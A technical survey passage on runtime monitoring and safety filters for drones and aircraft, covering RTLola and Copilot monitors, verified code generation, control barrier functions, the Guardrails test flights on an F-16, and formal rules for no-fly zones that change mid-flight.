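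In *Geofencing requirements for onboard safe operation monitoring*, Torens, Nikodem and colleagues (2020) conclude that a fence monitor without such a buffer may suit only the lowest-risk flights, if any. They recommend calculating the buffer from the aircraft's speed and dynamics, the weather and the manoeuvre that follows the alarm. If the monitor recalculates the buffer during the flight, a drone can continue in a smaller area when the wind rises, whereas a fixed buffer might force it to abort. In *Safe Operation Monitoring for Specific Category Unmanned Aircraft*, Schirmer presents an algorithm that calculates the buffer and can check many sides of a fence in parallel.

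Aviation authorities make similar allowances. The CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* divides a drone's operating space into a flight volume, where the drone must stay in normal operation, and a contingency volume. An alarm at the edge of the flight volume leaves the drone the contingency volume to stop in. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation authority, adds up the reaction distance, the braking distance and allowances for position errors. It calculates the braking from the drone's tilt angle. In the example, braking at 3 metres per second squared corresponds to a tilt of about 17 degrees.

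### RTLola at Volocopter

Volocopter is a German company that designs electric air taxis and cargo drones. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, report on three years of work with RTLola there. The test flights used the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kg over 40 km, and no passenger aircraft. The monitors covered five areas:

| Area | What the monitor checks |
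|---|---|
| Flight phases | whether the drone is always in a recognisable phase, such as take-off |
| Remote control | whether message numbers rise by one, and whether a control computer switches to the second controller within 200 milliseconds of losing the first |
| Geofence | how far the drone is from each side of the fence, and roughly how long until it crosses |
| Other aircraft | whether the positions that aircraft broadcast agree with a second sensor, since an attacker could fake the broadcasts |
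| System health | battery level, voltage drops, acceleration limits and disagreements between sensors before take-off |

The 200-millisecond rule is a typical deadline. When the computer loses the first controller, the monitor creates a temporary stream with a timer. The monitor deletes this stream on the switch to the second controller. If 200 milliseconds pass first, the stream reports a violation. The RTLola tutorial has a slightly different pattern that tests a condition exactly t seconds after an event. An engineer has to know which of the two a requirement means, because a drone that starts diverting 2 seconds after a notice and abandons the diversion at 4 seconds meets the rule "start diverting within 5 seconds" but would fail a test of whether it is diverting at exactly 5 seconds.

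Unlike the earlier one at DLR, the geofence monitor estimates the time until a breach. A drone 45 metres from the fence and flying towards it at 15 metres per second would reach it in 3 seconds. If the estimate uses the speed towards the fence, a drone flying parallel to the fence doesn't cause a false alarm.

Each monitor had to work in several environments, which came closer to real operation step by step:

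1. In *log-file analysis*, engineers run the monitor on recordings that meet or break the requirement and check its verdicts.
2. In *software-in-the-loop* tests, the monitor receives live data from a simulated aircraft. Most timing problems first appear here.
3. In *hardware-in-the-loop* tests, the monitor and the aircraft's software run on the limited hardware used in the aircraft.
4. In *flight tests*, the monitor runs while the aircraft is flying.

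The team tried every specification in at least two of these environments, but not every specification reached a flight test. During the test flights, the flight-phase and geofence monitors ran in the ground station and reported to the remote pilot, so they needed a working radio link. If the data stopped arriving, the geofence monitor could report the loss but not whether the drone was still inside the fence.

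Volocopter often changed the aircraft's hardware and software, and each test environment delivered its data differently. For example, log files were plain tables, while the test flights used a custom network protocol. The team kept the monitor unchanged and added one converter for the incoming data and another for the alarms. When the monitor starts, the input converter checks that the aircraft supplies every input listed in the specification, which reveals any missing sensor value before take-off.

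This separation works as long as the requirement remains valid when the hardware changes. Suppose engineers replace a GPS receiver with one that reports 3 times a second. A converter can translate its messages, but DLR's rule of at least 10 readings in 3 seconds would raise an alarm throughout the flight, since only 9 arrive. The engineers would have to change the specification and restart testing, beginning with the log files, because the earlier results apply only to the old version.

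The main result of the Volocopter paper is that one specification can remain in use from the first log file to the test flight. The paper doesn't list any faults found or report how much memory or computing time the monitors used.

*Tiny Drone, Tiny Resources*, by Baumeister, Bhaduri and colleagues, gives more exact figures for a much smaller drone, the 29-gram Crazyflie quadcopter. They ran RTLola monitors on it and flew it between waypoints inside a net. The flight controller and the monitor share a chip with 92 KB of working memory and 1 MB of program storage. The geofence monitor uses 0.6 KB of the working memory and 32 KB of the storage. If the drone breaches the geofence, the monitor makes it land immediately.

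The Crazyflie's monitor cannot allocate extra memory during flight, so engineers set a limit on how many objects, such as waypoints, it can track at once. If there are too many, the monitor drops one according to a fixed rule. Dropping objects would need care in a monitor that tracks other aircraft. If the limit were ten, an eleventh aircraft would cause the monitor to drop one of the others, and it would raise no alarm if the dropped aircraft came too close.

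### From structured English to C code

NASA's monitoring language, Copilot, also defines streams and triggers. It translates them into C, a programming language common in flight software. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, describe a chain of tools that produces Copilot monitors for ICAROUS, the NASA prototype that Humphrey and Muñoz studied. They follow one requirement through the chain:

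1. **Ordinary English.** While flying, the drone must stay at least 250 feet from other aircraft horizontally or at least 50 feet vertically.
2. **Structured English.** An engineer enters the requirement in FRET in roughly this form: "In flight mode, the aircraft shall always satisfy: horizontal distance > 250 or vertical distance > 50". FRET identifies the mode, the component, the timing and the required condition, and explains its reading of the sentence in words and a diagram.
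3. **Temporal logic.** FRET translates the sentence into H(flying ⇒ (h > 250 ∨ v > 50)). H means "at every moment so far", ∨ means "or", and h and v are the two distances.
4. **Copilot.** A further tool, Ogma, turns the formula into a Copilot specification and prepares the connections to the ICAROUS data.
5. **C code.** Copilot generates a function that the flight software calls at each step.

The core of that function could look like this, where ! means "not", && means "and", and || means "or":

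```
void step(void) {
    ok = ok && (!flying || h > 250 || v > 50);
    if (!ok) alarm();
}
```

The variable `ok` starts as true. The first line of the function makes it false as soon as the drone is flying and both distances are too small. It then stays false, because a later safe distance can't undo an earlier violation, so the alarm continues after the drone has moved away. An engineer who wanted the alarm to stop at that point would test only the current distances. Each call takes the same few operations, and the monitor stores only `ok` between calls.

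The first two steps differ slightly, because "at least 250 feet" permits a distance of exactly 250 feet and "> 250" does not. The difference is harmless here because it makes the requirement stricter, but the later tools would also carry a more serious mistake into the C code.

In this design, NASA would generate the monitors and install them before each flight. Loading new rules after take-off is a separate problem.

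Dutle and colleagues also point to R2U2, a monitoring program that other researchers have used to watch an automated system for managing drone traffic. The properties it checks are written in Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic, where operators such as "eventually" have a time limit. A traffic manager might require that a drone acknowledge each instruction within 10 seconds. The monitor then reaches a definite verdict on each instruction within that time.

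### Proving that the C code matches the specification

A bug in Copilot could produce a monitor that fails to raise an alarm when it should. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that addresses this risk by attempting to prove that the generated C code behaves the same way as the Copilot specification.

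They explain it with a thermostat. The monitor averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on if the average is below 18 °C and turns it off if the average is above 21 °C. The C program keeps the five temperatures in a *ring buffer*, a fixed-length list in which each new value replaces the oldest. All five start at 19.5 °C. If the first reading is 38.2 °C, the average rises to 23.2 °C and the heating goes off. If the next is 5.9 °C, the average falls to 20.5 °C and the monitor sends no command.

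CopilotVerifier covers every possible sequence of temperatures in three steps:

1. It shows that the specification and the C program start with the same five values.
2. It assumes that both contain the same five values, whatever these are, and lets both take one step with the same new reading. It then shows that they again contain the same values.
3. It shows that both give the same commands in this step.

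Since they agree at the start and no step can make them disagree, they agree for a flight of any length. Computer scientists call such a step-by-step match a *bisimulation*. For the thermostat, CopilotVerifier has to prove 44 small statements. Ten compare stored values, 30 show that the program stays within its ring buffer, and four compare the commands.

Scott and colleagues tried a monitor with a more complicated formula. It warns when a drone is no longer "well clear" of another aircraft, based on their distance and how soon they will be closest. CopilotVerifier still took less than a second to prove that the alarm in the C code matches the specification. Monitors are much easier to verify than the Executive was, because the generated code has no loops and each step depends only on the new readings and a short, fixed history.

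The work uncovered several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory. Another bug made the generated C code give the sign of zero as 1, although the specification language defined it as 0. A monitor that used the sign of the vertical speed to tell climbing from level flight would have treated level flight as a climb. Copilot's developers have fixed the bugs.

CopilotVerifier relies on other software being correct, including the compiler that translates the C code for the aircraft's processor. It usually treats calculations with decimal numbers as black boxes, so it proves that the specification and the C code carry out the same calculations in the same order, but not that rounding leaves the result accurate enough. The proof also doesn't cover the functions that respond to an alarm, and it would no longer apply if one of them overwrote the monitor's memory.

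### Warnings about mode changes at NASA Langley

Scott and colleagues used CopilotVerifier on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors received status information from the drone's other software and warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. A monitor can give this warning while a person is still steering if the data already show that the GPS signal is gone.

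To justify flying the monitors in the same vehicle, the team provided three kinds of evidence:

- a proof from CopilotVerifier that the C code matched the specifications
- randomised tests and memory measurements to show that the monitors used limited time and memory
- randomised tests to show that they would not crash

Only the first is a proof, but the tests for time and memory are more convincing than they would be for ordinary software because Copilot gives every monitor a fixed amount of memory and generates no loops. The evidence concerns whether the monitors were safe to carry. Scott and colleagues don't say how many flights the monitors made or whether they ever raised an alarm, so the evidence doesn't show how much danger they averted.

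### Limits of monitoring

Monitoring makes t(re-check) very short. A monitor could test within a fraction of a second whether a drone's route crosses a newly closed zone, but it would not find another route or show that the new route was safe. As Torens and colleagues write, monitoring can't make a flight safe by itself. Something else, such as a pilot, a landing routine or a safety filter, must respond to the alarm, and the response must still work in the situation that caused the alarm.

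A monitor also depends on the data it receives. Before the collisions in Tolleson, a monitor for the rule "stay at least 50 metres from obstacles" would have raised an alarm only if a sensor had detected the crane or a map had shown it. Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault in one of them, but the comparison can also go wrong. A simplified DLR specification calculates the position from the acceleration measured since the start of the flight and raises an alarm if the result differs from the GPS position by more than half a metre. A constant acceleration error of just 0.01 metres per second squared would push the difference past that limit after 10 seconds, even with a perfect GPS signal. DLR's full version compares averages over 10 seconds instead, which keeps old errors from accumulating.

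Even accurate sensors have some noise. If the position may be wrong by 5 metres, a reading of 47 metres from the fence doesn't show whether the drone still has the 45 metres it needs to stop. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026) is about monitoring with such imprecise readings. Without special methods, engineers can widen the margin to 50 metres and accept some unnecessary alarms.

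A monitor can be no better than its specification, and mistakes in a specification are easy to overlook. In the landing rule that Adolf and colleagues print, the alarm goes off only if the aircraft is in its landing state, still off the ground and past the 20-second limit. But the rule also sets the measured time to zero whenever the aircraft is in its landing state, so the alarm could never go off. This may be a misprint, since they report that the specification enforces the time limit. CopilotVerifier would not catch such a mistake, because C code that never raised the alarm would match the specification. Engineers could find it by running the monitor on the log of a landing that took too long.

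## A safety filter flown on an F-16

In *runtime assurance*, a simple, verified component watches an unverified controller and, unlike a monitor, overrides it when necessary. The unverified controller can be a neural network, a large program or a person. In September 2024, researchers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a runtime assurance system called Guardrails on a modified F-16 fighter while the pilot tried to break the limits it enforced.

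### Switching while the backup still works

The classic form of runtime assurance is the *Simplex architecture*, which has an unverified controller, a verified backup controller and a switch between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor doesn't need to know how the pupil makes decisions but does need to take over in time.

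F-16s already carry a safety filter, Auto GCAS, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and carries out the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

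The switch has to happen before the aircraft breaks a limit. As in the fence example, a drone can be on the permitted side but too close to stop, and then it will cross the fence no matter which controller is flying it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that obey the limits now from the *safe set*, the states from which the aircraft can keep obeying them.

In one common design, the switch tests every command before the drone carries it out:

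1. It predicts the drone's state one step later if the drone obeys the command.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover.
3. If the simulated drone stays within the limits and ends in a state where it can safely remain, the switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the drone starts the backup manoeuvre, which the switch found to be safe in the previous step.

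If the backup works from the starting state, it therefore works from every later state, as long as the simulation is accurate and the limits stay the same. The argument doesn't depend on the unverified controller, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof.

### Computing the last moment to act

A single simulation covers only one wind and one load. *Reachability analysis* computes every state the aircraft could reach under a range of conditions. It can run forwards from the current state, so that the switch acts if any possible path meets an obstacle. It can also run backwards from the forbidden region to find the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which the worst possible disturbance can force a violation whatever the controller does. The controller has to act before the aircraft enters this tube.

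The tube changes with the operating context. If a strong tailwind or a heavy load weakens the drone's braking, the edge of the tube moves farther from the fence, and a switch that still uses the old tube acts too late. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a robot discovering its surroundings through its sensors would, strictly speaking, need a new solution after every observation.

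Engineers have usually computed these tubes before the flight because each one took minutes to hours. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a program fast enough to repeat the calculation during operation. The program divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the forbidden region on a graphics processor. The table shows how long it took for models of one vehicle pursuing another.

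| Quantities in the model | Grid cells | Workstation | Embedded computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 133,000 | 9 ms | 29 ms |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 102 ms | 355 ms |
| 4 | 0.92 million | 16 ms | 54 ms |
| 4 | 6.8 million | 222 ms | not reported |

Adding quantities soon makes the calculation too slow. With 31 grid points for each quantity, four quantities give about 920,000 cells. A full model of a quadrotor's motion can have 13, which would give about 2 × 10¹⁹ cells. *SCRAMPPI* (2026), a planner for ground robots, took 0.055 seconds for a model with three quantities but 9.69 seconds for one with five. *PRREACH* (2025) uses a different reachability method to compute controllers for unmanned aircraft in hazardous conditions. Its average time ranged from 8 to 53 seconds, depending on the hazard, and its worst case, which involved wind, took almost 400 seconds.

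Weekly and Bayen also simulated six quadcopters fighting wildfires in shifting wind, and updated their calculation in 4 milliseconds. However, they used it to find which drone could reach a fire first, not to override unsafe commands. They left testing the constantly updated tube as a safety filter for future work.

Another approach is to do the slow computation before the flight. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) divide the possible conditions into ranges and compute beforehand where the backup controller can recover in each. During operation, their ground robot assembles the safe region for its current context from these results. Its decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. This is fast enough for almost any drone, but the approach works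 only in conditions the engineers prepared for.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A switch can make an aircraft lurch, and near a limit it may flip back and forth between the two controllers. A *safety filter* can intervene more gradually by altering the command as little as possible. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h, a number that is positive where flight is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

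dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a constant chosen by the engineers. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At the limit, it may not fall at all.

Suppose a drone is at a height of 150 metres, the permission rules set a floor of 100 metres, and γ is 0.2 per second. The drone's height above the floor, h, is 50 metres, so it may descend at up to 0.2 × 50 = 10 metres per second. The permitted speed falls as the drone gets lower. Even if the drone always descends at the maximum permitted speed, it is still 18 metres above the floor after 5 seconds and 7 metres after 10, and in theory it never reaches the floor.

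Many commands usually satisfy the condition, and the filter chooses the one closest to what the controller wanted:

minimise |command − wanted command|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ × h and the aircraft's own limits

If the controller commands a forward speed of 8 metres per second and a descent of 14, the filter reduces the descent to 10 and leaves the forward speed alone. If the controller commands a descent of 6, the filter changes nothing. This kind of optimisation problem is called a *quadratic program*, and a small computer can solve it hundreds of times a second.

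### When the floor rises

The floor is just a number in the formula for h, so the filter can apply a new one as soon as the drone receives it. No model checker has to search again. For the drone at 150 metres, the results are:

| New floor | h | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m (unchanged) | 50 m | a descent of at most 10 m/s |
| 140 m | 10 m | a descent of at most 2 m/s |
| 160 m | −10 m | only a climb of at least 2 m/s |

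With the floor at 160 metres, the filter can't guarantee that the drone is never below it, because the drone was already too low when the rule took effect. The filter can only make the drone climb to the floor, and at the slowest permitted climb the drone is still 1.4 metres too low after 10 seconds. Whoever sets the rule has to decide whether this counts as a violation or whether drones get some time to comply.

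The 140-metre floor can also cause trouble because the calculation assumes that the drone can change its vertical speed instantly. This assumption does little harm when the floor is fixed, because following the permitted curve from 10 metres per second requires braking at only 0.2 × 10 = 2 metres per second squared. But if the drone is descending at 10 metres per second when the floor jumps to 140, and it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 17 metres to stop and has only 10. It will sink about 7 metres below the new floor, even though h was positive when the rule changed.

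A better barrier function subtracts the stopping distance while the drone is descending:

h = height − floor − (descent speed)² / (2 × 3)

This gives 33 metres for the old floor and −7 metres for the new one, which correctly shows that the drone can no longer comply. The filter can therefore apply a new rule almost immediately, but its guarantee holds only if the drone is still in the safe set under that rule.

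### How Guardrails blends two commands

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flights of the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to test autonomous flight software. As far as they know, these were the first flights of a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft with a controller based on barrier functions.

Guardrails doesn't solve a quadratic program. That would require calculating how every small change in the aircraft's state affects its recovery path, which is slow for a model with eight quantities. Instead, it blends the pilot's command with a backup command:

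1. It simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state.
2. It finds the smallest margin, m, between the simulated path and any of the limits, and also checks that the turn can be completed.
3. It calculates a weight, λ = e^(−β × m), where β is a constant. If m is zero or negative, λ is 1.
4. It sends the aircraft the command (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

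Suppose β is 0.05 per metre. With a margin of 100 metres, λ is less than 0.01, and the pilot notices almost nothing. At 20 metres, the backup contributes 37% of the command, and at zero it has full control.

Jäger and colleagues criticise blending in general because the two commands can cancel each other out, which makes safety hard to prove. Singletary and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the backup full control at the edge of the safe set, where the simulation has just shown that the backup stays within the limits. The drawback is that λ depends on the aircraft's state and not on the pilot's command, so near a limit Guardrails may alter a harmless command that a quadratic program would leave unchanged.

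### What the pilot tried

The tests took place at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024 and comprised 14 test points in five flights. These were the main types:

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| load between 0.2 and 4 g | pulled hard on the stick | the load went over the limit by fractions of a g |
| height between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | tried to break through the ceiling, then the floor | the jet stayed between them but bounced gently near the limits |
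| geofence | flew straight at the fence, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | the jet turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
| geofence and floor | flew at the fence with the nose about 5 degrees down | the jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up; the pilot later took over and ended the test |
| geofence, floor and load | attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | the fence and floor held; the load again slightly exceeded its limit |

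Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate. That is fair for the height limits and the geofence, but not strictly for the load. Guardrails capped the commanded load at 4 g, but the aircraft exceeded it because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. The team suggests leaving a margin below the limit or using a better model. The bouncing occurred because λ kept rising and falling while the pilot pushed against the limit. A stronger intervention would reduce the bouncing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

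Guardrails always supervised a human pilot in these tests, although the VISTA can also fly under AI control. A skilled pilot deliberately trying to defeat the filter is a demanding test, and the proof doesn't depend on who gives the commands. But a faulty program might change its commands much more abruptly than a person. The pilot could also take over from Guardrails, which isn't possible on a drone that nobody is watching. The published tests used limits set in advance, so they don't show what happens when a fence or floor moves during the flight.

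### From a fighter jet to a small drone

In some ways, a small drone is easier to protect than a jet. In outdoor tests, the same method stopped a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h before it reached a virtual fence, again with a human giving the commands. The quadrotor's backup manoeuvre was to brake to a near standstill. A jet has to turn instead, and at 200 metres per second and a bank angle of 60 degrees, the radius of a level turn is about 2.4 kilometres. A fixed-wing drone flying at 30 metres per second with the same bank angle would need about 53 metres.

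Small drones can also do the calculations. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a quadrotor solved its quadratic program 250 times a second on its own computer and made three flights among nine obstacles. However, a motion-capture system measured its position 240 times a second, which a delivery drone can't expect outdoors. In *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the drone instead detects obstacles with its own range sensor. The filter is part of PX4, an open-source autopilot, and uses only the nearest points, up to a limit such as 100, to save computing time.

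The model in Guardrails ignores wind, a simplification that is much harder to carry over to a small drone. A wind of 10 m/s is 5% of the speed of a jet flying at 200 m/s, but two-thirds of the speed of a drone flying at 15 m/s. A heavy parcel also changes a small drone's braking far more than a few extra kilograms change an F-16's.

### Limits that conflict

Each limit rules out some commands, and sometimes the limits together rule out all of them. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) warns that tight acceleration limits can leave the quadratic program without a solution. Separate filters can also work against each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, so it might avoid the ground and then fly through a geofence.

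Guardrails avoids some conflicts by checking one backup manoeuvre against all the limits together. The level turn takes the aircraft away from the fence without losing height. Hobbs and colleagues consider such integrated designs better at finding a solution but much more expensive to develop.

A rule change can make previously compatible limits conflict. In the simplified model of the F-16, a jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 180 metres of altitude while pulling out at 4 g, and about 510 metres at 2 g. If someone lowered the load limit from 4 to 2 g while the jet was in this dive 300 metres above the floor, the jet could no longer obey both the load limit and the floor. Engineers therefore have to decide before the flight which limit the filter should prioritise.

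### Wrong models and false readings

A filter can be mathematically correct and still fail because its model or its data are wrong. In the simulations of *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering*, the quadrotor passed obstacles with as little as 0.000 to 0.001 metres to spare. Such margins satisfy the formula, but on a real drone a tiny position error could cause a collision.

*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) tested what happens when an attacker manipulates a simulated drone's sensor data. The drone was supposed to stay inside a square. Random noise and a small shift in the data did no lasting harm, because the filter had some tolerance and a buffer. Other attacks drove the drone out of the square while the filter was running. A second filter, designed for such attacks, brought it back.

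Engineers can add buffers, assume the worst wind in a stated range and check the sensors against one another. Auto GCAS doesn't intervene if a system it relies on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. But this leaves the aircraft unprotected during the failure.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) describe a more basic difficulty in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*. Runtime assurance needs trusted inputs and a switch simpler than the controller it supervises. If a drone recognises obstacles with a neural network, the programs that detect unfamiliar images are often neural networks too. With several monitors and backups, the decision logic may become as hard to verify as the original controller. Enforcing a minimum altitude or a geofence is much easier, because the filter needs little more than the drone's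 position and speed.

### Intervening too early

A cautious filter can make an aircraft less useful. With γ at 0.2, the delivery drone has to start slowing from 10 metres per second when it is 50 metres above the floor, although it could stop within 17 metres. Raising γ to 0.3 lets it start slowing at 33 metres but uses its full braking of 3 metres per second squared. At 0.5, it would start slowing at 20 metres and need more braking than it has.

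Guardrails also began to act relatively far above the floor. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a cautious reachability analysis required a ground robot to stay under backup control for 12.45 seconds after a switch. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 187 metres in that time.

People may turn off a system they find too intrusive. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn off Auto GCAS. Its developers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should step in only within the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground.

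In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) propose letting the unverified controller try again when the safety layer rejects its action. The safety layer sends back the limits that the action violated and requests a new one. If the new action passes the same check, the safety layer accepts it; otherwise, it uses its own safe action. The guarantee still holds if the check is sound and a safe action is still available after the wait for a new one. *Synergistic Simplex* also works out when the safety layer may use results from machine learning, such as detected lane markings, without weakening the guarantee.

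The system was designed for obstacle detection in cars, but the idea would suit the delivery drone. If the customer's garden lies below the new 140-metre floor, an ordinary filter would slow the descent and leave the drone hovering near the floor until its battery ran low. A planner that received the new limit could send the drone back to base instead. However, planning again takes time, and near the edge of the safe set the drone may not have enough.

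### When no fallback is safe

All these methods need a state in which the aircraft can safely remain. Hobbs and colleagues suggest hovering or circling, but a drone can do either only until its battery runs out. Landing avoids that limit but may be dangerous above a crowd or a motorway. A backup that engineers verified for open fields may therefore be useless in a city, even if the drone carries it out perfectly.

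One remedy is to prepare several backups and choose among them during the flight. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) goes further and removes the need for a verified backup controller. Any program, including a neural network, may propose a recovery plan, and a verified checker tests it during operation. If the program doesn't find a new safe plan in time, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. In the paper's simulations, this kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

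The stored plan is safe only under the conditions and rules that the checker used. If an authority closes the airspace along the recovery route, the drone may have no permitted command or fallback, and it has to find a new fallback before it reaches the closed zone.

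## A no-fly zone or mission rule that changes during the flight

A drone has the least time to find a new fallback when an authority closes the zone it is already flying in. Suppose an air ambulance has to land in a street, and air traffic control closes the airspace within 400 metres of the landing site. A delivery drone is flying inside this zone at 15 metres per second, 210 metres from the nearest edge. The usual property for a no-fly zone, "the drone is never inside the zone", is false from the moment the closure takes effect, and no decision policy could make it true. Engineers therefore need a *transition rule* for the time between the old rules and the new ones, such as "leave within 30 seconds by the shortest safe route".

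### How permission rules change today

In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration closes airspace at short notice with temporary flight restrictions, for example around a wildfire or a presidential visit. It publishes them as notices, which operators have to check for. If a notice appears during a flight, the operator or a data service has to pass it on to the drone.

EU countries can designate *U-space*, airspace where drones may fly only with the support of certain digital services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) sets the rules. Before each flight, the operator requests an authorisation from a certified service provider, which checks the planned flight against other flights and airspace restrictions. The provider must keep checking after take-off. If a new restriction appears or a crewed aircraft has an emergency nearby, the provider updates or withdraws the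 authorisation, and the operator must comply.

In controlled airspace, air traffic control can also move the boundaries of U-space to make room for crewed aircraft, which is legally termed *dynamic airspace reconfiguration*. According to EASA's *What are the applicable U-space regulations?*, a companion regulation, 2021/665, contains the provisions for this, and a third regulation requires crewed aircraft in U-space to make themselves conspicuous.

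EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-ATS* (2022), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, describes how to limit disruption. Air traffic control can lower the U-space ceiling so that crewed aircraft pass above the drones, close one section down to the ground, or close the whole U-space. If it lowers the ceiling or closes a section, drones follow their updated authorisations or go straight to a landing point the operator chose before the flight. If it closes the whole U-space, they all go to their landing points. A safety filter could handle a lower ceiling by updating its altitude limit, but a closed section may require a new route.

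The regulation requires providers to send new restrictions "in a timely manner", and EASA considers it difficult to set a fixed minimum notice. For comparison, it cites ED-269, an industry standard for geofencing, which suggests warning the operator at least 2 minutes before the closure and early enough for the drone to fly out in time. The standard also suggests an earlier advisory, either 10 minutes ahead or five times as far ahead as the warning. The drone in the example could fly 1,800 metres in 2 minutes, easily enough to leave the circle.

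Engineers can't count on those 2 minutes, because a closure notice without a start time applies immediately. EASA expects air traffic control to let drones finish their current flights, possibly on a changed route, except in emergencies. If waiting for them to finish would delay the closure too much, drones should at least get enough time to leave the area or land.

An operator can also change the mission. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) describes a drone patrolling at high altitude when someone in a red jacket goes missing nearby. The operator wants it to stop patrolling, fly low and search for red objects. This changes the drone's goals and where it may fly, and requires image-processing software it didn't have at take-off.

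### Writing the transition rule

Two formulas express most of the rule for the air ambulance:

□ ( (closure received ∧ inside) ⇒ ◇≤30s ¬inside )

□ ( (closed ∧ ¬inside) ⇒ (¬inside W reopened) )

A drone inside the zone when it receives the closure must be outside within 30 seconds, and a drone outside must stay there until the zone reopens. W is a form of "until" that also allows for the zone never reopening. Without the second formula, a drone could leave the zone and fly back in.

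The drone needs 210 / 15 = 14 seconds to reach the edge of the no-fly zone. If turning takes 10 of those seconds, the software has 4 seconds to read the notice, find a route and check it.

Whoever writes the rule also has to state when the 30 seconds begin. If they begin when the drone receives the notice, and the notice takes 20 seconds to arrive, the air ambulance may still meet the drone 50 seconds after the closure. If they begin when air traffic control issues the notice, the same delay leaves the drone only 10 seconds, which isn't enough.

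EASA's guidance permits a drone to land at an approved point inside the circle. A drone that does this would break the first formula, because it never leaves the circle. The engineers can correct this by replacing "¬inside" with "¬inside or landed at an approved point".

"By the shortest safe route" is harder to express, because it compares the drone's route with all the routes it didn't take. A monitor that has data only from the actual flight can't test this. Engineers could instead require a route at most 20% longer than the best one the planner found. They also have to define "safe". Suppose the shortest way out crosses a school playground and the next-best exit is 330 metres away. The drone would need 22 seconds to get there and 10 to turn, 32 in total. It can't both meet the deadline and avoid the playground, so someone has to decide beforehand which requirement the drone should break.

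### A route checker that reads rules as data

Engineers can avoid a new proof for every closure if a verified program reads the rule as data. *Formal Development of Policing Functions for Intelligent Systems* (Bogdiukiewicz, Butler and colleagues, 2017) describes such a program, a *route validator* for a ground station that controls several drones. A separate planner, either a person or an algorithm, proposes routes, and the validator checks them before the station sends them. In simulated missions, the researchers switched between the two kinds of planner without changing the validator.

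They developed the validator in Event-B, a method in which engineers start with a short mathematical description of the requirement, add details in steps, and prove that each step preserves the requirement. The last step is close to the C program that runs in the ground station but leaves out details such as memory handling.

No two drones may come closer than a minimum distance. Each route is a list of positions with times, and the drone flies between consecutive positions in a straight line at constant speed. The validator takes a segment from each of two routes and checks the period when both drones are flying them. If the drones move apart throughout that period, they are closest at the start. If they approach each other throughout, they are closest at the end. Otherwise, they are closest at the one moment in between when the distance stops shrinking. One calculation per pair of segments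 is therefore enough to find how close the drones come.

The minimum distance is an input. If an authority raised it from 100 to 200 metres, the operator would have to run the validator again, but nobody would have to repeat the proof.

The design also allows for the delay between sending a drone a new route and the drone adopting it. Until the drone adopts it, it is unclear at the ground station whether the drone is flying the old route or the new one. The validator therefore compares the new routes with one another and with the other drones' old routes. If every pair keeps the minimum distance, it doesn't matter which drone changes course first. This would be useful if several drones had to leave the ambulance's circle at once.

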